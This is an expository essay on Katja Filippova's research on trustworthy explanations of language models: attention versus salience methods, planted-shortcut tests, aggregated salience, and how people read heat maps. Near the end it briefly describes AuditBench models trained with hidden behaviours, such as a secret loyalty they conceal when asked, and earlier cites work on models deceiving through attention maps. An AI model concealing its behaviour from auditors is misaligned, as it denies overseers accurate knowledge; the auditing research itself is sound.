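# Katja Filippova on what makes an explanation of a model trustworthy

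## The 2020 argument: developers need faithfulness, and attention does not supply it

Katja Filippova is a research scientist at Google who works on natural language processing. Her Google Research page lists papers on shortening sentences, stopping text generators from making unsupported statements, and explaining why a language model gave an output. She wrote nearly all of her work on explanation with co-authors, and Jasmijn Bastings, also of Google, is first author of the two best-known papers.

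A language model is a neural network that turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through many layers of arithmetic. A developer can read every number and still not know why the model called a film review negative. An explanation here is an account of why the model made that prediction. It is often a heat map, the input text with its most important words highlighted. Several methods produce such maps, and their maps often differ for the same model and text. In her papers since 2020, Filippova examines when a developer should believe one.

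### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier papers had often treated as one. A faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, while a plausible one convinces people. To show how much the two can differ, they imagined a system whose heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model decided.

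Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion of an explanation is no evidence of its faithfulness, because anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it doesn't match the model. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

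### The dispute over attention

The attention mechanism entered language processing through machine translation and is now a core part of language models. It gives each position i in the text a nonnegative weight αᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. The model multiplies the vector hᵢ at each position by its weight and adds the results to get c = Σ αᵢhᵢ, which the rest of the computation uses. Because each position has one weight, researchers can show the weights as a heat map over the text, and many published these maps as explanations.

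Jain and Wallace (2019) knew of no formal test of this practice, so they ran one in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which carry information from word to word as they process a text. If attention picks out the important words, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients (explained below). The agreement was weak, with a rank correlation of about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. Jain and Wallace then searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the trained model put much of its attention on "waste". A substitute set of weights put it on "was" instead, and the output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They cautioned that gradients are no ground truth either, and that a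 prediction may have more than one good explanation.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, starting with the highest, and counted how many they had to remove before a classifier changed its answer. Removing only the highest weight usually left the answer unchanged. Removing weights in order of their gradients instead tended to change the answer sooner. In every model with an encoder (layers that blend context into each word's vector before attention is applied), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This strongly suggests that the blending causes much of attention's poorer performance in the models with encoders.

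The substitute weights drew an objection from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, one text at a time, inside a model whose other parts had learned to work with the original ones. No trained model had ever produced the rival heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

- They forced the weights to be uniform. On two news datasets performance hardly moved, so those datasets could settle nothing about attention.
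- They retrained the same model from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On a task of spotting diabetes in hospital records, its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms, with 1 the maximum) was 0.753, against 0.404 with uniform weights.
- They trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions with different attention. This worked to a degree that varied with the dataset, but on diabetes its weights took the simpler model only to 0.503.

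Learned attention therefore carries information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that it offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that its worth depends on whether one wants plausibility or faithfulness. In parallel work, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues showed in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that a model can depend on words it gives almost no attention, and that its attention maps then mislead the people who read them.

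Another objection was that most of the negative results came from text classification. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) found that attention makes little difference to performance on that task, so the results might not carry over to translation, which needs attention.

### What the explanation is for, and for whom

In their position paper *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) reported no new experiments and instead asked what people wanted attention weights for. They also presented the paper in a recorded talk at the EMNLP conference on 16 November 2020.

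Their argument begins with the goal of an explanation. Many papers in the debate never state this goal, but researchers usually want to find the input tokens that mattered most to a prediction. The papers also seldom name the intended user, who is typically a model developer rather than a member of the public. A developer wants to understand the model and perhaps repair it, and the model's reasons need not resemble human ones. A heat map that matches human intuition but not what the model does would hide the fault the developer is looking for. Faithfulness is therefore a key concern for this user, and plausibility is a lesser one.

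For developers who want faithful explanations, input salience methods are an alternative to attention designed for that purpose. They score each part of an input by its importance to a prediction, and they typically take into account the whole computation, from the word vectors to the output. Attention weights describe only one point in that computation. By then the vector at the position of "waste" may already hold information from "what a" and "of time", so a high weight there need not mean that the word "waste" was important. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the standard could use them as the explanation instead.

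The remaining argument for attention is convenience, since the model already computes attention weights for every prediction. Bastings and Filippova reply that computing a gradient takes one line of code and, for many of the methods, at most an extra backward pass through the network. They conclude that, for this goal and user, it is "impossible to make an argument in favor" of attention.

The case against raw attention is sound, and I think most readers of the 2019 experiments would agree, but the case for salience is less complete.

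A salience method can cover the whole path from input to prediction and still summarize it poorly. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) report that researchers have also manipulated gradient-based maps, producing very different maps with little effect on the prediction. This is similar to the finding that counted against attention. The 2020 argument establishes that salience methods are designed to measure the right thing, but not how often they measure it correctly.

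### Four ways to score a word

Here f(x) is the model's score for the class of interest, xᵢ is the vector of token i, and ∇ᵢf is the gradient, or how fast f changes as each number in xᵢ changes. The table shows four of the methods that Bastings and Filippova describe and the results each one gives on two toy functions, in which each "token" is a single number. The first function is f = 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. The second is g = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), with both inputs at 1.

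| Method | Score of token i | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖ | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient×input | ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ | 0.3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), for k = 1 to m | 0.3 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0) | 0.3 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

The column for f shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution, a distinction that Bastings and Filippova take from earlier work and emphasize. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. By that measure the first token ranks higher, 3 against 1. But the first token supplied only 0.3 of the output of 2.3, while the second supplied 2. The other three methods measure this contribution, and they reverse the ranking. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference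 with an image classifier, where a gradient shows how to make a picture more of a cat rather than what makes it a cat now. A developer who asks why the model gave this answer wants to know how much each token contributed.

The function g is a problem case for gradient methods because it stops rising once its inputs add up to 1, much as a classifier may already be certain after one damning phrase. At (1, 1) it is flat, so the gradient and gradient×input are both zero. Integrated gradients gets round this flatness, known as saturation, by starting from a baseline input b (all zeros here) and averaging the gradient over m small steps towards the real input. With many steps, each token gets a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, somebody has to choose the baseline, and Bau Lab's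 *Week 7*, a course page on input attribution, warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

Occlusion fails on g for a different reason. If either token is deleted, the other still makes the output 1, so both appear to have no effect. Real texts have the same redundancy. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sport may contain several sentences that reveal its topic, any one of which is enough for the classifier. Occlusion also requires running the model again for every token.

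Bastings and Filippova also cover layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that starts from the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, with special rules for each type of layer. They don't endorse any of these methods over the others. In the following years, Filippova and co-authors studied how to choose between them, using shortcuts planted in the training data.

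### Limits the authors set themselves

The paper explicitly limits its conclusion to one goal and one user. Bastings and Filippova still consider it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model. They also allow that attention may be a useful explanation for a different user, citing an experiment in which attention trained on human guidance helped people finish a task faster. In later work with other co-authors, Filippova goes further and treats faithfulness itself as unnecessary for some purposes.

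They also acknowledge weaknesses in salience methods. Erasing a word leaves a text unlike the model's training data, so the score may drop because the input is strange, not because the word was important. The same doubt applies to any test that checks a heat map by deleting the words it highlights. More basically, a list of one score per token is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". It cannot show that "not" matters because "good" comes next. Extensions can score pairs of words, but Bastings and Filippova doubt that anyone could fully understand a deep network's prediction from the input tokens alone.

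### Attention in large language models

Much of the field has since accepted the point about raw attention. *Order in the Court*, a 2021 comparison of explanation methods, cites the paper's question and includes attention without defending its use. Bau Lab's course page advises students against using raw weights to judge which inputs mattered to an output, but allows using them to see what a single layer is doing.

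The 2019 studies mostly examined small classifiers with a single layer of attention, but newer models have many layers. A three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, which makes 672 separate sets of weights with no obvious way to choose among them. Some researchers have tried to trace attention through all the layers at once. Lyu and colleagues describe one such method, attention rollout, which looked better than raw weights in early comparisons but did almost as badly in a later test of faithfulness.

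Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) defend attention more successfully in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They accept that averaging the weights across heads is unreliable. In their example, a small Microsoft model correctly answered a question about an American football kicker's shortest field goal. One head gave most weight to the three distances in the passage, while two others gave most weight to apparently unrelated text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learn how much each head should count. They delete random parts of many training inputs, record how the probability of the model's response changes, and fit one coefficient per head to predict those changes. For a new text, the score of a passage is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by its head's coefficient. The results match those of methods that run many deletions for every new text, with far less computation.

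This weakens one part of the 2020 argument. Bastings and Filippova saw no compelling reason to use attention, partly because gradients took so little computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation and memory significant for large models, whereas attention weights are already computed. The two papers are closer on the main question of faithfulness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removing a token, which is occlusion, and they justify using attention by showing that it predicts this effect. Their method also shares occlusion's weakness, since the deletions used to obtain its coefficients produce unnatural inputs.

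Saliency methods have not consistently beaten attention either. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a popular way of comparing methods, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps about 80% of the text, so it can look more faithful than one whose scores average 0.3 simply because it keeps more words. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share, then compared attention, gradient and deletion-based methods on versions of Llama and Mistral. No method dominated when they tested whether the highlighted words were enough to preserve the output, but their own method did well when they tested whether removing those words changed it. Their method combines attention with gradients, so that a token scores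 highly only if the information drawn from it also pushes the output towards the word the model produced.

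## Testing salience methods against planted shortcuts, 2021–2022

The 2020 paper left developers with a family of salience methods and no way to choose among them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how far the methods can disagree with a film review that contains the name "eastwood". Gradient L2, the gradient norm from the table above, gave that token the highest score in the text, gradient×input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model reacts to people's names could not tell from these scores whether the review confirms the suspicion.

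Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, found more disagreement between salience methods on newer models. They compared integrated gradients with a related method, DeepLIFT, on SST2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for a recurrent network but 0.05 for DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models).

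Researchers had tried to settle such disagreements without knowing which tokens the model used. They compared heat maps with human reasoning, with gradients, or with the drop in the model's probability when they deleted the highlighted words, and they reached conflicting recommendations. Each of these comparisons can mislead, as explained above. Another test retrains the model without the highlighted features, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if the retrained model does equally well with some other feature, researchers will wrongly conclude that the original one did not matter. Deletion tests are still common. For example, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to compare methods on six models.

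### Planting a shortcut

Filippova and her four co-authors on the 2021 paper arranged to know the answer in advance. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data but that nobody expects to hold when the data shift slightly. Classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, for instance, largely ignore the rest of a review that contains "3 out of 10". Experimenters who plant such a rule themselves, and confirm that the model uses it, know which tokens a faithful method should rank highest. The protocol has six steps:

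1. Choose the type of shortcut that a salience method ought to reveal.
2. Insert the shortcut into copies of some training texts and label those copies by the rule. Make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another, of the same architecture, on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data relies on the shortcut.
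5. Rank the tokens of each synthetic test text with every salience method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut. With a single-token shortcut, one special token means class 0 and another means class 1. With a token-in-context shortcut, those same tokens decide the label only if a third token is also present. With an ordered-pair shortcut, the order of two tokens decides the label, and neither token has any effect alone.

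Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrated the ordered-pair shortcut in a Google blog post with the same title as the paper. They added two nonsense tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", to the model's vocabulary. The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes first, whereas "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its positive label. Training on both kinds of text stops the model from treating either token alone as a cue.

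In step 4, the model trained on the mixed data must score close to 100% on the synthetic test set, which shows that it learned the rule and applies it consistently. The model trained on the original data must do no better than chance on the same texts. Otherwise, ordinary sentiment words might explain the first model's high score. In the experiments, every model trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7%, and every model trained without one scored 50%.

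### Precision@k and mean rank

Let D be the set of synthetic test texts, G(x) the planted tokens in text x, k their number, and Tᵣ(x) the r tokens that a method scores highest. The two measures are:

precision@k = (1/|D|) Σₓ |Tₖ(x) ∩ G(x)| / k

mean rank = (1/|D|) Σₓ min{r : G(x) ⊆ Tᵣ(x)}

Precision@k is the share of the top k tokens that were planted. Mean rank is how far down the list a developer must read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks "zeroa" first and "onea" fifth in the example above, only one of the top two tokens is planted, so precision@2 is 0.5. The developer has to read five tokens to find both, so the rank is 5.

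The rank formula here follows the paper's verbal definition. The formula printed in the paper, even in its November 2022 revision, has a set difference the wrong way round. It would give every text a rank of 1, although the paper reports mean ranks above 200.

### What the tests found

Bastings and colleagues presented the results at the EMNLP conference in December 2022. They tested BERT, a transformer with 109 million parameters, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with about 5 million. Besides SST2, whose texts average 20 tokens, they used IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. Three datasets and three shortcuts gave nine settings for each model.

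They tested LIME alongside the gradient methods. LIME repeatedly hides random sets of tokens, fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. The table gives precision on SST2.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
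| Gradient L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

LIME used 3,000 altered texts per example, replacing words with a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. Integrated gradients started from a mask-token baseline for BERT and from zeros for the LSTM.

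Gradient L2 scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine BERT settings, and 0.87 and 0.96 in the other two, which both involved long IMDB reviews. On the LSTM, it scored only about 0.5 in all six settings with a two-token shortcut.

Gradient×input did poorly on BERT but had perfect precision on every single-token shortcut in the LSTM. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, however, its precision on the LSTM fell to 0.35, and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ordering. Testing it only on single-token shortcuts would have greatly overstated its reliability.

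A method's settings could matter as much as the choice of method. BERT's gradient for one token is a list of 768 numbers. The L2 norm measures their overall size, but in an average the positive and negative numbers can cancel out. Averaging cut precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had used the average, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For BERT on ordered pairs in SST2, it was 0.71 with mask tokens, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding tokens.

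Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient L2 only to developers who use BERT and want to know whether a simple combination of tokens could decide the label. For another model, task or type of shortcut, developers should run the protocol again, because a method's success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend a "dry run", in which a developer trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the planned method highlights it. Testing small classifiers this way takes little compute. All the experiments in the 2022 paper took 35 hours on Google's TPU chips.

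### Why a measure of sensitivity won

The success of gradient L2 doesn't fit well with the 2020 paper, in which Bastings and Filippova said that gradients measure sensitivity, not saliency. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. This might explain the difference between the models, but not why sensitivity beat the measures of contribution on BERT.

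Part of the answer may be that the test is less demanding than the standard in the 2020 paper. Precision@k depends only on which tokens rank highest and ignores the size and sign of their scores. The output is often sensitive to a token that decides the label, so such a token is likely to rank high. Gradient L2 can locate a shortcut, but because it is never negative, it cannot show which class the shortcut favours. It may also detect shortcuts well without measuring how much each token contributed.

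*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind covered in the model's training. Ranking the planted tokens correctly does not show that the scores meet the first condition. The protocol comes closer to meeting the second than deletion tests do, because the model trains on texts with and without the special tokens.

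### Objections to planted tests

Bastings and colleagues chose nonsense tokens because no original text contains them, so the data hold no counterexamples to the planted rule. They modelled the two-token shortcuts on natural ones such as "3 out of 10", which makes a review negative although "3" alone does not.

Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by planting ordinary words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A classifier that ignored the articles could expect only 50% accuracy, so their model had to be using them to reach 97%. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention. The random labels provide very strong proof that the model relied on the articles, but they also leave it nothing else to learn. Bastings and colleagues' protocol still requires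 the model to learn the original task, which is closer to what developers face.

Zhou and colleagues also tested for false alarms, which precision@k does not measure separately. In one dataset, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, an average of 12.0% of the attention weight went to those articles and 12.6% to the irrelevant articles in the first half. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) applies a similar check to language models by inserting irrelevant text into prompts and measuring how much importance its method assigns to that text. Zhou and colleagues' results varied widely between runs, so the 2022 paper's reliance on a single run for all its results is a weakness.

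A more basic difficulty is that the developer must guess the type of shortcut before testing for it. The guess can be inexact, since the developer doesn't need to know which words are involved, and on BERT gradient L2 did well on all three types. But all three types consist of particular words. A model that judges whether one sentence implies another may rely on how many words the two share, and a few highlighted tokens would hardly reveal that rule. Filippova and Ebert say that developers should repeat the protocol for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap.

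### Ground truth or human intuition

Neely and colleagues drew a different lesson from the disagreement between methods. They doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. They advise practitioners to try several methods and have people judge whether the results match human intuition for the case at hand. One of their examples is content moderation, where a moderator needs to see quickly why a model flagged a post.

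For that user, an understandable highlight has some value in itself. But the advice is risky for a developer looking for shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg, and later Zhou and colleagues, argued that an explanation's agreement with human judgment is evidence only of its plausibility. If a model relies on "zeroa" and "onea", a person will think a faithful heat map is wrong and prefer an unfaithful one that highlights "charming".

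The doubt that a single ideal ranking exists is harder to dismiss. In one SST2 sentence, six methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet their average rank correlation was 0.01. Precision@k works better in such cases because it ignores the order of tokens below the top few. Neely and colleagues themselves plan to build toy data with one guaranteed correct ranking, which is close to what Bastings and colleagues had done.

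### Planted tests in language models

Researchers have since planted ground truth in larger models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes an experiment that used actors' names as shortcuts in film reviews. Early layers of the language model added information to the name's representation, and later attention heads used that information to change the prediction. A salience method built on those heads separated shortcuts from other tokens better than the existing methods it was compared with. Like the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, it uses attention selectively, according to each head's effect on the output.

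The recommendation of gradient L2 for BERT may not carry over to models that generate text. Huang and Chan note that a gradient method must then compute scores at every generation step, and noise can build up across steps. The 2022 test also did not include layer-wise relevance propagation. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) credits AttnLRP, a version of that method for transformers, with state-of-the-art faithfulness.

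Other researchers plant whole behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different tools, and its success rate with each tool measures how useful that tool is. The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only the model's prompts and answers, although tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped.

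These tests also depend on checking that the model has the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than 50% of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than an unmodified control model, by a margin whose 95% confidence interval lay wholly above 20 percentage points. These conditions closely resemble the two checks of Bastings and colleagues. Only seven models passed, so if a tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be the model rather than the tool.

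Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Developers usually implant them with narrow fine-tuning, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results can depend on the implanting method and may not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) applies the same approach to training-data attribution, using synthetic facts as the ground truth.

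### From single highlights to patterns in a dataset

A faithful heat map still explains only one prediction. A developer who sees "not" highlighted in one text cannot tell whether the model always reacts to it that way, and reading thousands of maps is impractical. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, combine the maps. They score every token with gradient L2, following the BERT results above, and put each text's five highest scores into a vector with one position per vocabulary item. K-means clustering then groups texts whose predictions depended on similar tokens.

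They applied this to 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative, and asked for five clusters. In four of them, the top tokens were mostly words such as "terrible" and "worst". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Of the reviews in that cluster, 98% contained a numerical rating, which the model could use to classify them without the rest of the text. The cluster included half of the 245 such reviews in the sample. The developer could find this problem without guessing in advance that it involved ratings.

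When Ebert and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, it did poorly on the same task. This is some evidence that the ranking obtained with nonsense tokens also holds for a natural shortcut. Another of their comparisons shows the limits of planted tests. Clustering BERT's internal summary of each text isolated a planted two-token shortcut perfectly, as the salience vectors did, but on the real ratings its best cluster had a precision of only 0.12.

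A developer can start debugging from the clusters, which suggest which words the model relies on, and then change those words to see whether the predictions change. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar sequence that begins with the data, first looking for attributes that correlate with the labels and then testing causally which of them the classifier uses. The salience vectors discard word order and position, so their clusters cannot distinguish "zeroa" before "onea" from the reverse.

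## What people understand from an explanation, 2022–2023

A heat map can rank the right tokens first and still give its reader a false idea of the model. The tests with planted shortcuts could not detect this, because they scored the maps by formula and involved no readers. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) considered what the person who receives an explanation understands from it, in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. Filippova is the last of the paper's five authors, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in 2023.

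A person's mental model is what they come to believe about how the system works. For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system's behaviour don't contradict it. In their example, someone who believes that a ball hidden under a cup still exists will see it again when the cup is lifted, so the observation doesn't contradict the belief. The definition follows cognitive scientists, who often describe the purpose of explanation as generalizing to new cases and predicting them.

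This definition does not include faithfulness, which the paper calls a "useful but not necessary" condition because it can contribute to coherence but is not the only way to achieve it. People accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of correctness, and an explanation of a neural network that is both completely faithful and readable by people is probably unattainable.

### The parts of a complete explanation

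Jacovi and colleagues took their account of a complete explanation from research on how people explain human behaviour. People readily explain non-human things the same way. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, for example, viewers attributed human-like behaviour to simple moving shapes. Someone who hears why an AI system did something may therefore fill in whatever the explanation omits by imagining how a person would have acted in the system's place.

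The paper illustrates the parts with an imaginary accident in which a self-driving car hits a wall. Debris on the camera had made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was travelling at that speed when a bump it could not detect threw it off the road.

| Part | Meaning | In the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Representation causes | Things that shape how the system represents its situation | The sign, the camera and the debris |
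| Internal representation | How the system represents the situation, correctly or not | The limit is 50 km/h, and the car should not exceed the limit |
| External causes | Things that affect the outcome but not the representation | The bump |
| Contrast case | A similar situation in which a cause, and so the outcome, differs | With a clean camera, the car would not have misread the sign |

A contrast case can also be a real event. For example, the same car might have driven the same road a week earlier with a clean camera, at 20 km/h, without an accident. Someone who confuses the types of cause will expect the wrong things. An owner who blames only the bump, for example, will expect a smoother road to solve the problem, but the car will still misread the sign.

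### What a highlight leaves open

Suppose a classifier labels the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a heat map highlights "Mexican". The reader learns that this word made a difference to how the classifier represents the review (a representation cause), but not what the classifier represents when it processes the word or which changes to the word would matter. One person may think of a nationality and imagine "Best Indian I've ever had!" as the contrast, while another may think of a category of food and imagine "Best fish I've ever had!"

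The highlight may be entirely faithful, in that the classifier does depend on the word, but these two people will expect the classifier to behave differently. If it responds only to nationalities, the second person will wrongly predict how it handles reviews of fish restaurants.

The ordered-pair shortcut described above has the same problem. Even when gradient L2 ranks both planted tokens at the top, a developer who sees "zeroa" and "onea" highlighted could easily conclude that either token affects the label alone, when only their order matters. A sentence containing "zeroa" but not "onea" would contradict that conclusion.

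Jacovi and colleagues found a similar gap in explanations that point to influential training examples. In their example, a model classifies a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is a training image of a tiger that influenced the prediction. The reader may conclude that the model has learned something about the cat family, or that it associates striped fur with eating meat. If the model then wrongly classifies a lion as a non-carnivore and the explanation is the same tiger, the reader may take the tiger as a contrast and ask what it has that the lion lacks. Neither explanation shows how the model relates the two pictures, and a reader who settles on stripes might expect the model to classify a zebra as a carnivore.

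Other methods describe the model's representation but leave out what caused it. A concept-based explanation might report that the model detected whiskers in the cat picture. The reader will probably assume that the model was detecting the cat's whiskers, although it may have mistaken blades of grass for whiskers. Explanations in ordinary language can also leave out the cause, and Jacovi and colleagues suspect that their human-sounding wording makes people more likely to attribute human reasoning to the model.

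This analysis is qualitative and uses invented cases with a fictional reader. It shows that these misunderstandings are possible, but not how often real people have them.

### How laypeople read word highlights

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) provides some of the missing evidence. In its experiment, 50 crowdworkers each read 150 short sentences from online reviews, with red shading that supposedly showed how important each word was to a sentiment model. They rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7 for its importance to the model, giving 7,500 ratings. The shading was based on random scores, so the experiment tested how people read the shading, not whether they understood a real model.

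The strength of the shading had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should, but word length and sentiment also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area, and fell beyond that length. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also received higher ratings. Schuff and colleagues think participants were partly answering the easier question of which words they themselves would have found important. One participant gave a full stop only a 3 despite its red shading, and commented that it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

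Schuff and colleagues repeated the study twice. In the second study, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings on a fact-checking task. In the third, 60 people gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews scored by integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. Sentiment had a significant effect in the first but not in the third, so the evidence that people substitute their own judgment is weaker. The third study also compared shading with bar charts, which give every word the same space. The bar charts removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions.

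In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues reproduced the word-length effect with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They also found that the shading of one word changes how people rate the next, so the apparent importance of "York" can depend on the shading of "New". The direction of this effect depended on whether the two words formed a phrase, and it differed between random scores and scores from a real model.

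These errors happen at an earlier step than the ones in the restaurant example, where the reader at least understood how important "Mexican" was. But the participants were all laypeople, and developers who use heat maps every day may read them more accurately.

### Complete narratives and interactive questioning

Jacovi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to give the whole narrative: what in the input, the training data or the algorithm caused which representation, how that affected the outcome, and what change would have altered it. The second is to let people question the system. A contradiction then doesn't mean the explanation has failed, because people can revise their mental model and test it again. The reader of the restaurant review could submit the "Indian" and "fish" versions and see what happens to the prediction.

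People like narratives. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 participants to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanations much better), the averages on six measures, including trust and understandability, were between 0.83 and 1.33. They remark that the highlights gave a "what" without a "why", which is close to the diagnosis of the restaurant example.

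But these written explanations show how the first remedy can go wrong. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews, then prompted a language model to judge each review and justify its verdict with the kinds of cues the interviewees had described. The researchers did not test whether the explanations were faithful, so the participants' preference is evidence only that the explanations were plausible. The language model may have filled in the missing parts of the narrative, as a human reader would have.

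The reasoning text that many language models now write before an answer also looks like a complete narrative. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether people can follow it in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). They removed one sentence at a time from two models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed when the model rewrote it. They then showed 80 participants the later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which earlier sentence's removal had changed it. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

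In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that mentions 60 m is the natural choice. Removing a sentence like the correct answer here may change what the model writes next without changing how it solves the problem. The 29% may therefore understate how well participants understood the arithmetic, even though they could not tell which sentences affected which.

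The evidence for interactive questioning is mixed. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He and Aishwarya (2025) found that people understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when they could discuss its explanations in a conversation than when they viewed them on a dashboard. But both groups relied on the system too much, and conversations run by language-model agents made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that both interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding.

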